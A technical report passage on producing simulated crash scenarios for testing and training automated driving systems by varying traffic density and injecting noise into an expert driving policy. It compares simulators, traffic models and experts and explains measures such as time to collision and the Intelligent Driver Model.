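# Generating crash scenarios in driving simulators by varying traffic density and adding noise to an expert driver

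## What the method does and why it is needed

Crash scenario generation produces simulated collisions that engineers and researchers use to test or train automated driving systems. One low-effort method is to run an already competent driving program through simulated traffic of different densities, add random noise to its steering, throttle and braking, and record which runs end in a crash. This combination has no standard name. Its parts come from imitation learning (training a program to copy a demonstrator), safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a penalty for dangerous outcomes), simulation testing and traffic safety research.

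In one possible run, a simulated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the middle lane of a busy motorway and starts to move left into a gap. The car ahead in the left lane brakes, the gap shrinks, and the expert steers back to the right. But the added noise keeps pushing the steering left for another half second, which delays the correction. The car is drifting sideways at about 1 m/s, so in that time it moves half a metre, which is all the clearance it had, and its front corner hits the car in the left lane.

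The ego vehicle is the car under study, and the background traffic is all the other simulated road users. A policy is a rule or trained network that maps what a vehicle observes to steering, throttle and braking. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used simulator of the same name in which every vehicle has a policy. At each time step, the simulator calls all the policies, applies their outputs and advances the simulation. By default, its background cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and their closing speed. The expert policy, or expert, is the competent policy that drives the ego vehicle before noise is added. It often has access to exact simulator state, such as its neighbours' true speeds, which a real car would have to estimate from sensors.

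An episode is one simulated drive, which ends on arrival, in a crash or at a time limit. The seed is the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as the map and the traffic. With the same seed, the lane change above can be rerun without noise to see whether the crash still happens. Different seeds can also produce the same scenario. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes a MetaDrive experiment with test seeds 10000 to 10019. The simulator divides the seed by the number of available scenarios and uses the remainder. With the default of 100 scenarios, those test seeds became scenarios 0 to 19, which the policies had already trained on.

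The simulation also has to be closed loop, meaning the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the alternative, replaying recorded traffic, to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but don't react to the ego vehicle. In a replay of the lane change, the car behind would keep its recorded speed even with the ego vehicle half in its lane. Some collisions in such a replay would therefore be of little use for studying driving.

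### Why crashes are scarce

Crashes are rare per kilometre driven. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over about 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, or one per 533,000 miles (858,000 km). Because many crashes involve two or more vehicles, this overstates how far a single vehicle travels between crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists 10,945,000 drivers in those same crashes, or one involvement per 301,000 miles (484,000 km), which is a fairer comparison for one simulated ego vehicle. The official count also leaves out unreported crashes. NSC estimates 13.1 million crashes for the year with these included, a little over twice as many. Deaths are far rarer, at an estimated 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

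Police reports seldom record how every vehicle moved in the seconds before a crash, which is the information a learning system most needs. Naturalistic studies, in which volunteers drive instrumented cars for months, record these movements but include few crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that even SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic study, captured only one to two thousand crashes over millions of miles. Most were minor, and many lacked some of the synchronised sensor data.

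A good expert driver rarely crashes, so running it unmodified in a simulator produces few crash scenarios. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with the same network driving every vehicle. For a long evaluation, they reduced the noise that their simulator, Gigaflow, adds to vehicle motion, raised the control frequency and set every vehicle to prioritize safety. A vehicle then averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents.

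How much this matters depends on the simulator's speed. Gigaflow's training runs cost under $5 per million km, so an incident would cost around $15 (probably somewhat more at the higher control frequency). People with a simulator that fast could wait for crashes to happen. A simulator that runs at thirty times real time would take seven months to cover 17.5 years of driving.

The crashes that do occur are often useless. The same policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios on Waymax, a simulator that builds its scenarios from Waymo's recorded drives. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187. In 55.6%, a background vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the ego vehicle. In 41.7%, the scenario began with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact. Only the remaining five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

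Some experts are weaker. The MetaDrive expert in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) reached its destination in 86% of episodes, and its drives still incurred safety penalties. The other 14% may not all be crashes, since a car can also fail by leaving the road or running out of time. A weaker expert makes crashes easier to produce, but it also makes it harder to tell which were caused by the added noise and which by the expert's own mistakes. An expert's good record can also depend on how the other vehicles drive. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) were trained in a similar way to Gigaflow's but did worse on outside benchmarks, probably in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

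### What people want the crashes for

One use of generated crashes is to test driving systems. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2025) traces how developers moved from accumulating road miles to scenario-based testing, which puts the system directly into selected situations. Proving a highly automated system safe by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving. For testing, the valuable part of a generated crash is the situation that led to it: the positions, speeds and intentions of the vehicles around the gap. The noise was added to the expert driver, so a different system placed in the same situation without noise may well not crash, and that is a legitimate test result.

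A warning model estimates from the last few seconds of driving whether a collision is coming, so it needs training data with many lead-ups to crashes and many similar moments that ended safely. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) presents CARLA-Collide, a large set of automatically generated collisions from the simulator CARLA, with annotations and text descriptions. The dataset was created partly to add variety, because some earlier simulated accident sets contained only collisions at intersections.

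The third use is training a safer policy. A network that learns by copying good drivers rarely sees how dangerous situations develop, because good drivers rarely get into them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle ahead slows to a stop. The policy trained by copying never learned to slow down and go around it, which the paper attributes to the rarity of such moments in the training data. A policy trained through closed-loop interaction braked early and then passed the stopped vehicle safely. A crash is most useful for this training if it comes with a record of what the expert would have done at each step.

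### Crashes, near misses and time to collision

In this report, a crash is an episode in which the ego vehicle makes contact with another road user or an object. Published counts differ. In MetaDrive's standard tasks, Li, Peng and colleagues define the crash rate as the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle hits another vehicle, and they count leaving the road separately. In their safe-driving tasks, the episode continues after a collision and the simulator adds a cost of 1 for each time step in contact, so one long collision can add more to the total than two brief ones.

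Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. For one vehicle following another, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{x_L - x_F - l_L}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ is speed, $l_L$ is the length of the leading vehicle, and the subscripts stand for leader and follower. Suppose the follower is doing 25 m/s and the leader 15 m/s, their front bumpers are 24.5 m apart, and the leader is 4.5 m long. The gap is 20 m, it is closing at 10 m/s, and the TTC is 2 s. If neither vehicle changes speed or direction, they touch in two seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the formula gives no value.

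Because of that last condition, two cars that are partly side by side at the same forward speed during a lane change have no TTC under this formula, even just before they touch. Detecting an imminent sideswipe therefore requires a measure that also includes sideways movement.

A near miss is an episode without contact in which a safety measure passes a stated threshold, such as TTC falling below 1.5 s. Any count of near misses has to state the threshold, because there is no agreed value. Li, Cao and colleagues find no consensus on how dangerous a TTC between 1.0 and 2.5 s is, and they point out that many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. They still want near misses in the data, because near misses are much more common than crashes and the riskiest ones contain much of the same information about how crashes begin.

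### What density and noise each change

The density setting controls how much traffic is on the simulated road. At higher densities, the ego vehicle meets smaller gaps, more merging and more braking ahead. The expert has more to deal with, though it is as competent as before. In dense traffic, a single lane change can also make the cars behind brake and speed up again, in a stop-and-go wave that travels back along the road.

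Noise injection changes how well the ego vehicle handles the map and the starting traffic, without changing either. The noise scale, σ (sigma), is the typical size of the disturbance, and the correlation time is how long a disturbance persists before it becomes unrelated to its earlier value. The steering error in the lane change was harmful because it persisted, whereas one that flipped direction every few hundredths of a second would mostly have cancelled itself out.

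The method can vary traffic density and noise independently, and the four combinations tend to yield different results. The effects of the two controls still overlap somewhat, because once noise has pushed the ego vehicle halfway out of its lane, the traffic reacts and the expert faces a situation it would never have entered by itself.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Low density** | Mostly uneventful drives, useful as a baseline and as examples without a crash | Loss of control with few vehicles nearby: leaving the road, hitting barriers |
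| **High density** | Many close interactions that the expert mostly resolves; near misses, and some crashes that background vehicles cause | Most of the contacts with other vehicles, such as sideswipes and rear-end crashes, including many that no competent driver would have |

These tendencies may not hold in every simulator. For instance, if traffic is dense enough to crawl, crashes may be fewer and slower. Crashes take the least simulation time to generate in the bottom right cell. But if a warning model is trained on crashes only from that cell and safe driving only from the top left, it could do well by detecting crowded roads and wobbly steering, without learning how a collision develops.

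### Whether a policy can fail, and how often it would

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate two tasks that are easy to run together. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances over an episode, $f(x)$ the resulting sequence of states, and $\psi$ a safety requirement such as "the ego vehicle touches nothing". Falsification means finding any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. One example is enough. Failure probability estimation means computing

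$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

which is the share of violations when disturbances occur as often as they do in the real environment, a distribution written $p$.

A generated crash serves as falsification in a limited sense, because it shows only that this expert crashes in this simulated traffic under this disturbance. If the same seed without noise ends safely, the finding is about how much disturbance the expert can tolerate in that situation. Its importance then depends on whether real cars experience similar disturbances and how closely simulated crashes resemble real ones. A run of episodes without a crash proves less, although confidence grows with the number of episodes.

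Random noise can produce more varied crashes than a directed search, which steers the disturbances towards failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Random noise is not steered towards any one failure, but many more of its runs end without a crash.

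Neither approach yields $P_{\text{fail}}$ directly, because the person running the simulator chooses the noise and density to cause crashes. Suppose 1,000 episodes of 1 km each, with high density and high noise, produce 120 crashes. That is about one crash every 8 km, compared with one crash involvement per 484,000 km on American roads. The simulated rate depends on the settings, and lowering σ would reduce it.

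Estimating how often the lane-change crash would happen on real roads requires knowing how often that kind of gap comes up and how often a disturbance that large coincides with it. If the gap came up once per 1,000 km, the disturbance coincided with one in 10,000 of those gaps, and the two together always led to a crash, there would be one such crash per 10 million km. If either guess is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer, and more runs at the same settings would not reveal the error.

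## Choosing the simulator, the surrounding traffic and the expert driver

The simulator, the background traffic and the expert largely determine which crashes can happen, before anyone sets a traffic density or adds noise. MetaDrive is a reasonable default because it runs fast on an ordinary computer, simulates a car's chassis and wheels, generates new roads automatically and lets the user replace the background drivers.

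### Comparing simulators

Li, Peng and colleagues ran MetaDrive at 300 steps per second on a standard PC with ten rule-based background cars. If a step covers 0.1 s, that is thirty times real time, and 10,000 one-minute episodes would take about five and a half hours. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of about 1,390 controlled-agent steps per second on a powerful workstation. This figure includes a separate step for each vehicle controlled by a policy under study, so it isn't directly comparable to MetaDrive's 300 steps of the whole simulation.

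CARLA produces much more realistic camera images, but it is slow. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) puts its speed at a few to tens of steps per second. At 20 steps per second, the same 10,000 episodes would take about three and a half days. The extra time may be justified for a warning model that has to work from camera images. If simpler images will do, it is faster to find the crashes in MetaDrive with the cameras off, then rerun only those episodes with the cameras on.

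The small simulator highway-env runs hundreds or thousands of steps per second by treating the road as a flat plane. In its usual setup, the driver chooses between actions such as speeding up, slowing down and changing lane. This suits quick experiments, but the driver sets no steering angle that noise could disturb. Noise could only replace one manoeuvre with another, so it could not produce the slow sideways drift in the earlier lane-change crash.

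Other simulators start from recorded traffic. According to *V-Max* (2025), Waymax, GPUDrive and Nocturne are limited to Waymo's motion dataset, while nuPlan uses its own recordings. Waymax and GPUDrive run on graphics processors, which makes them a hundred to a thousand times faster than MetaDrive or nuPlan. *GPUDrive* (2024) reports a peak of 2.3 million agent steps per second. That figure includes every road user in every scene, so it is not directly comparable with MetaDrive's 300.

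| Simulator | Sensors | Vehicle physics | Background traffic | Crashes it represents poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Lidar, colour and depth cameras, simple graphics | Rigid body | IDM by default; also replay or trained policies | Crashes that depend on what a camera can make out |
| CARLA | Realistic cameras, other sensors | Rigid body | Usually rule-based or replayed | Rare crashes, because it runs so few episodes |
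| highway-env | Positions and speeds | Simplified motion on a plane | Rule-based, replaceable | Skids and gradual drift |
| Waymax, GPUDrive | Positions and speeds; GPUDrive can also imitate lidar | Simplified motion | Replayed or simulated drivers | Skids; with replay, any crash that depends on others reacting |

The simplified motion in the last row is usually a kinematic bicycle model, which moves the car wherever its wheels point, so the car cannot skid or spin. MetaDrive can produce crashes that involve skidding or spinning. In an example in MetaDrive's *Environments* documentation, an IDM driver takes an empty curve and arrives safely with wheel friction set to 1.2, but leaves the road when friction is set to 0.1.

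The physics also affects whether an expert works. Zhu and colleagues trained two policies under the same conditions, one with a bicycle model and one with full vehicle physics, then tested each in the other's simulator. The bicycle-trained policy reached its goal in every case in its own simulator but in only 47.3% of cases under full physics. The test let cars continue after a collision, and the policy trained with full physics still reached its goal in 99.5% of cases under the bicycle model. However, 48.2% of its cars hit another vehicle, up from 4.6% in its own simulator. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase to over-steering, since the policy was correcting for forces that the bicycle model lacks. An expert should therefore drive in the simulator where it was trained, or at least pass a new test before it is used in another.

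Rerunning a crash without noise is informative only if the simulator is reproducible. CARLA's step length can vary with the computer's load unless the user fixes it. A useful check in any simulator is to run one seed twice with noise off and compare every vehicle's final position. In reactive traffic, a tiny difference can grow until the second run contains a different situation.

### How the Intelligent Driver Model works

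The IDM sets a car's acceleration $\dot v$ as

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = d_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,(v - v_L)}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

- $v$ is the car's speed and $v_L$ the speed of the vehicle ahead.
- $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- $d$ is the current gap and $d^*$ the desired gap.
- $d_0$ is the gap the driver leaves in a stationary queue.
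- $T$ is the desired time headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap beyond $d_0$ when both vehicles travel at the same speed.
- $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking.
- $\delta$, usually 4, sets how sharply acceleration tails off near $v_0$.

Suppose a car is doing 25 m/s, 100 m behind another doing 15 m/s. Let $v_0$ be 30 m/s, $T$ 1.5 s, $d_0$ 2 m, $a$ 0.73 m/s², $b$ 1.67 m/s² and $\delta$ 4. Then

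$$d^* = 2 + 37.5 + \frac{25 \times 10}{2\sqrt{0.73 \times 1.67}} \approx 152.7 \text{ m}$$

$$\dot v = 0.73\left[1 - 0.48 - \left(\frac{152.7}{100}\right)^2\right] \approx -1.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The car starts to brake gently when the TTC is 10 s. If the gap were only 20 m, the same formula would give about −42 m/s², which is more than four times the acceleration of gravity and far harder braking than tyres allow. Yet if the leader holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is only the closing speed squared over twice the gap, or 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s².

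IDM cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead because they start braking early, brake much harder than necessary if the gap gets short, and have no reaction delay in the basic formula. Human drivers look away and misjudge speeds. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, say that such errors are the main cause of real crashes, and that models trained purely on recorded driving cannot predict them either. If noise makes the ego vehicle brake suddenly, an IDM car behind it will nearly always stop in time, so the data will have too few crashes in which an inattentive driver hits the ego vehicle from behind.

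### Where the IDM breaks down

The formula uses only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so a cut-in can suddenly shorten the gap. If noise pushes the ego vehicle into a lane 5 m in front of an IDM car travelling 10 m/s faster, the IDM car must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision. If its limit is 8 m/s², it hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s.

Background cars rarely cut in this closely. Simulators often pair the IDM with MOBIL, a lane-changing rule that forbids a change if the new follower would have to brake harder than a set limit, typically 4 m/s². So the ego vehicle will make most of the tight cut-ins in the data.

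The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has no term for a car crossing at a junction, because that car is not ahead in the lane. The simulator therefore needs separate rules for which car goes first, and crashes at junctions will depend more on those rules than on the IDM.

Limited braking can also cause the model to crash during ordinary following. On a slippery road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², a 10 m gap closing at 10 m/s ends in a crash, because avoiding it would take 5 m/s². Some simulators may let background cars brake as hard as the formula requires, which would prevent these crashes from appearing. It's worth checking whether the simulator caps braking before generating any scenarios.

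### Rule-based and learned human drivers

A builder who wants more humanlike traffic might replace the IDM with a network that copies recorded drivers. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of traffic model in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They built the models from 40 of the 60 recordings in highD, a collection of about 110,000 vehicle trajectories that drones recorded over six German motorways. They then ran the models on a simulated three-lane motorway.

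Among the rule-based models, they fitted the safety margin and desired speed of the Gipps model, which keeps enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. They fitted the reaction time of the Krauß model, which also calculates a safe speed, and $v_0$, $T$ and $d_0$ for the IDM. All three models used MOBIL for lane changes, with standard values because highD contains only about 5,600 complete lane changes.

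The learned models were a simple neural network (MLP), a network that outputs a range of possible actions with probabilities (MDN), and an attention model that also uses the previous few states. Two random drivers, which picked accelerations regardless of the traffic, served as a baseline.

| Model | Type | Crash rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rule-based | 0.00 | 0.00 |
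| Krauß | Rule-based | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| MLP | Learned | 63.13 | 75.36 |
| MDN | Learned | 49.35 | 41.17 |
| Attention | Learned | 44.60 | 4.99 |
| Random | Random | 90.75 | 52.24 |
| Random, wider sideways range | Random | 98.17 | 87.16 |

The IDM's typical fitted headway works out to about 0.4 s, much shorter than the 1.5 s in the braking example, so its low crash rate does not come from long following distances.

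Ordinary measures of realism would not have revealed the learned models' flaws. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's speeds, accelerations, gaps and relative speeds with the human data. The MLP had the smallest average difference, 0.03 against 0.31 for the IDM, even though it crashed in most cases. A model can match the human distribution of speeds and still drive at the wrong speed for the gap in front.

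Larger learned models may do better. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested SMART, a network that predicts the motion of all road users together. It scored 0.74 on a standard realism measure, against 0.67 for the IDM and 0.80 for recorded human driving. But when SMART drove the ego vehicle, it left the road more often than the other drivers they tested. A learned traffic model therefore needs a separate test of how often it crashes before it is used here.

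### How crash-prone traffic contaminates the data

If background cars cause crashes on their own, many of the recorded crashes will have little to do with the expert or the noise. A background car may drive into the ego vehicle from an ordinary position, or two background cars may collide and block the road. A warning model trained on these episodes would learn the defects of the traffic model.

The problem also gets worse as traffic gets denser. Suppose each background car has an independent 1% chance of causing a crash during an episode. At least one car then causes a crash in about 10% of episodes with 10 cars and about 33% of episodes with 40. Someone comparing the two settings might conclude that dense traffic is three times as dangerous for the expert, even though the expert's driving had not changed.

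Replayed traffic, which cannot react, has a similar effect, and noise makes that effect worse by pushing the ego vehicle further from its recorded path. Reactive rule-based traffic is usually a better starting point for this method, even though it doesn't reproduce human mistakes.

### Choosing an expert

**Rule-based drivers.** The simplest expert is the IDM itself, with a lane-changing rule. In MetaDrive, one setting puts it in control of the ego vehicle. Its decisions are easy to explain, which helps in working out why a crash happened, but it has the weaknesses described above at junctions and when another car cuts in.

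**Policies trained by reinforcement learning** can merge and negotiate more assertively, but they may depend on the traffic they trained with. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. The policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, even over 100 billion training steps.

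A **privileged planner** uses exact simulator state to test several possible paths and follows the best. PDM, which won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, assumes that every other vehicle will hold its speed and direction for the next 4 s. It uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths with different target speeds and scores them on safety, progress and comfort. It replans from the car's current position, so it should cope fairly well after noise has moved the car. On a benchmark of mostly routine driving, PDM scored 97.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 91.5 for a self-play policy.

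But PDM cannot change lanes, so it would never have started the lane change in the earlier example. In 1,000 interactive scenes with IDM traffic, its overall score was 24.0, against 46.7 for the self-play policy. Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid that hands control to the learned policy when all of PDM's candidates fail. It scored 98.4 for avoiding collisions on the routine benchmark and 48.5 overall on the interactive scenes. A hybrid like this looks like the best of these options for a builder who wants crashes during merges and lane changes.

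The MetaDrive expert in the 2021 paper *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* is an example of an expert that crashed even before any disturbance was added. Its developers trained it for a long time by reinforcement learning, with a doubled penalty for collisions. It had the success rate of 0.86 mentioned earlier and a mean episode cost of 1.26, which counts collisions with cones and warning triangles as well as vehicles.

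One episode can collect several points, so the cost is not the share of episodes with a crash. If all the cost had come from the 14% of episodes that failed, those would have averaged 9 points each. Some of the successful episodes probably included collisions too.

The policy that learned under this expert's supervision would have been the better choice. It succeeded almost as often, in 85% of episodes, with a mean cost of 0.56. A low cost alone can mean that the car is driving very slowly. Another policy, trained only to copy the expert, had a cost of 0.13, but it averaged about 15 km/h and reached its destination in 57% of episodes.

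### Testing the expert before adding noise

A baseline test, done before generating any crashes, should run the expert without noise at every planned traffic density. It should use the same simulator, traffic model, road types and time limit as the later runs. It should also run the noise code with σ set to zero, to catch mistakes in that code early.

Record every failure:

- collisions, with who hit whom and whether the expert could have avoided it
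- departures from the road
- episodes that ran out of time, along with the average speed
- crashes between background vehicles, even if the ego vehicle was nowhere near.

The count of failures should include those caused by the surrounding traffic. Otherwise, a bad traffic model can pass the test and then fill the dataset with crashes it caused.

Suppose 12% of episodes in dense traffic end in a crash when noise is added to the expert. If the expert crashes in 1% of episodes at that density without noise, about one in twelve of the noisy crashes might have happened anyway. If it crashes in 6% without noise, about half might have, and faults in the expert or the surrounding traffic may account for as many crashes as the noise does. Averaging the noise-free crash rate over all densities could hide this, because the expert may almost never crash in light traffic.

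If the expert causes most of the failures, the builder needs a better expert or a lower maximum traffic density. If background cars cause most of them, the builder has to change the traffic model. Many time-outs suggest gridlock or an expert that is too cautious to merge. After any such change, the builder has to rerun the whole test, since an expert that was safe in one kind of traffic may not be safe in another.

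## Varying the traffic density

The density setting is easy to change but hard to interpret, because the traffic the ego vehicle meets also depends on the map, how fast the traffic moves, and when the simulator adds and removes cars.

### From a setting to vehicles per kilometre

MetaDrive's traffic density setting defaults to 0.1. According to the documentation, the value has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles. In the documentation's check on ten maps, a setting of 0.1 gave an average of 8.0 vehicles and 0.5 gave 43.4, so a setting five times as high produced about 5.4 times as many vehicles.

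The number did have units in PGDrive, an earlier simulator from largely the same team. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, define density as the number of vehicles per lane per 10 m. PGDrive places

$$N = \frac{D \times L \times X}{10}$$

vehicles on a map, where $D$ is the density setting, $L$ is the total road length in metres and $X$ is the average number of lanes. A setting of 0.1 is then nominally 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, or one every 100 m, and 0.5 is one every 20 m.

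If MetaDrive followed this formula exactly, its ten maps would average 800 m of lane by the first count and 868 m by the second. Both counts are for the same maps, so the formula can only be approximate for MetaDrive.

Even an exact formula would give only the average over the whole map at the start of the episode. The traffic near the ego vehicle matters more for crashes, and it can be measured directly:

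1. At each time step, count the background vehicles up to 100 m ahead of and behind the ego vehicle, in lanes going the same way.
2. Divide by the length of lane in that window.
3. Average the result over the episode.

On a three-lane road, the window covers 0.6 km of lane, so an average of nine vehicles means 15 per lane-kilometre. The window covers less lane near the end of a road, so the code should recalculate the lane length each time. At junctions, crossing traffic should be counted separately.

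### How MetaDrive's traffic modes change what the ego vehicle meets

MetaDrive has four traffic modes, which differ in when background cars start moving and whether the simulator replaces them.

| Mode | Background cars start moving | When a car arrives | What the ego vehicle meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (default) | When the ego vehicle comes close | The simulator deletes it | Cars pulling away from a standstill, all along the route |
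| Respawn | At once | The simulator returns it to a spawn point | Flowing traffic at a fairly steady density |
| Hybrid | When the ego vehicle comes close | The simulator returns it to a spawn point | As in trigger mode, with replacement traffic later on |
| Basic | At once | The simulator does not replace it | Flowing traffic that thins out during the episode |

In the MetaDrive paper, Li and colleagues say they designed trigger mode to maximise interaction with the ego vehicle and respawn mode to maintain traffic density.

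The traffic mode can affect how many cars the ego vehicle encounters as much as the density setting does. For example, if a 1 km road starts with a car every 100 m, the ego vehicle might drive along it at 15 m/s. In trigger mode, the cars wait for the ego vehicle, so it reaches all ten. In basic mode, they start moving immediately. If they travel at 12 m/s, the ego vehicle gains only 200 m on them in the 67 seconds it takes to drive the road, so it catches two.

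Trigger mode also creates conflicts with cars that start moving as the ego vehicle approaches. Suppose a stationary car starts moving when the ego vehicle is 50 m behind it and doing 15 m/s. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the ego vehicle doesn't brake, they collide after 5 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s. A competent expert will brake in time, but noise can delay the braking. A dataset made in this mode may therefore contain many rear-end crashes with cars that have just pulled away, which would be rare on a real motorway.

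Respawn mode is the better choice for comparing densities because the traffic doesn't thin out during the episode. However, queues can form before the ego vehicle reaches them. The builder should also check that the simulator never places a respawned car directly in the ego vehicle's path. The same mode should be used at every density level.

### Why more traffic does not always mean more crashes

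More neighbouring vehicles create more conflicts but also slow the traffic. In the simplest textbook model, speed falls linearly as density rises, until the traffic stops. The table below assumes 25 m/s on an empty road and a standstill at 120 vehicles per lane-kilometre. It also assumes that conflicts per minute are proportional to density times speed, since faster traffic closes gaps more quickly.

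| Vehicles per lane-km | Mean speed (m/s) | Conflicts per minute (relative) | Conflicts per km driven (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 40 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 80 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5 |

A one-minute episode at the highest density has no more conflicts than one at the lowest, but five times as many per kilometre. So two people running the same simulations could disagree about whether the densest traffic is the most dangerous if one counts crashes per episode and the other counts them per kilometre.

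Real traffic is more complicated than this. The share of conflicts that end in a crash also changes with density. In denser traffic, smaller gaps leave less room for a sideways drift, but lower speeds leave more time to correct it. During a half-second delay, a car travels about 10 m at 20.8 m/s and about 2 m at 4.2 m/s.

The number of crashes also depends on how a crash is defined. Some benchmarks ignore collisions below a fixed strength, which removes more crashes from dense traffic than from light traffic because collisions in slow-moving traffic are weak.

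### NoCrash and its deadlocks

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, the best-known test of driving policies at different traffic densities. This CARLA benchmark uses the same 25 routes in empty, regular and dense traffic. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit, without a collision stronger than a fixed threshold.

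All five policies in the original comparison did worse as traffic increased. The best, a camera-based network that copies an expert, succeeded in 97% of episodes in the empty town, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, its success rates were 90%, 56% and 24%.

Failed episodes in these figures can be timeouts as well as crashes, so the steep rise in failures may not mean an equally steep rise in crashes. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twice with different random seeds and compared how the two versions' episodes in dense traffic ended. One version hit other vehicles much more often, while the other timed out more because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

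The benchmark itself caused some of the time-outs. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) found that the dense setting often caused congestion, so they added a level called busy. In *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2023) wrote that the default dense setting always leads to deadlocks at junctions, and they used the busy level instead.

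CARLA users set the number of vehicles on the map, so comparing traffic density between towns requires dividing that number by road length. Town01 has about 2.9 km of drivable road and Town02 has about 1.4 km.

| Town and level | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Vehicles per km of road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, dense | 100 | 250 | 34 |
| Town01, busy | 120 | 120 | 41 |
| Town02, regular | 15 | 50 | 11 |
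| Town02, dense | 70 | 150 | 50 |
| Town02, busy | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Changing the traffic from dense to busy reduced the number of pedestrians but not the number of vehicles. In Town01, the busy level has 20 more vehicles than the dense one. Pedestrians in CARLA sometimes step into the road without warning, which stops the cars. With enough pedestrians, the stopped cars probably queue back through the junctions.

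Town02 gives a fairly clean comparison of the dense and busy levels, because it has the same number of vehicles at both. Zhang and colleagues tested two experts there in new weather. Their own expert, Roach, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 83% of episodes at the dense level and 95% at the busy level. CARLA's rule-based Autopilot, which they had tuned, succeeded in 81% and 91%. Vehicle density alone does not explain why either expert did better at the busy level.

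The two experts also failed in different ways at the busy level. Roach hit 0.11 pedestrians and 0.04 vehicles per kilometre but never got blocked. The Autopilot hit no pedestrians, but it hit 0.18 vehicles per kilometre and got blocked at that same rate. It makes an emergency stop for any hazard, and its cautious predictions can leave it stuck in dense traffic.

The busy level did not remove every deadlock. When Xiao and colleagues ran Roach in Town02, it succeeded in 100% of episodes in empty and regular traffic and 84% in busy traffic. They attribute its failures to deadlocks, but their results also include some collisions with vehicles, so deadlocks probably don't explain every failure. Roach had scored 95% at the same level two years earlier. The two tests used different versions of CARLA, which may explain part of the gap. A density level that works in one version therefore needs to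 be checked again in the next.

A car can also get blocked for reasons unrelated to traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a camera-based policy got blocked 19.4 times per kilometre in busy traffic and new weather. The cause was a rendering fault that turned reflections in puddles black, and the policy apparently treated them as obstacles.

### Testing the same kind of driver at several densities

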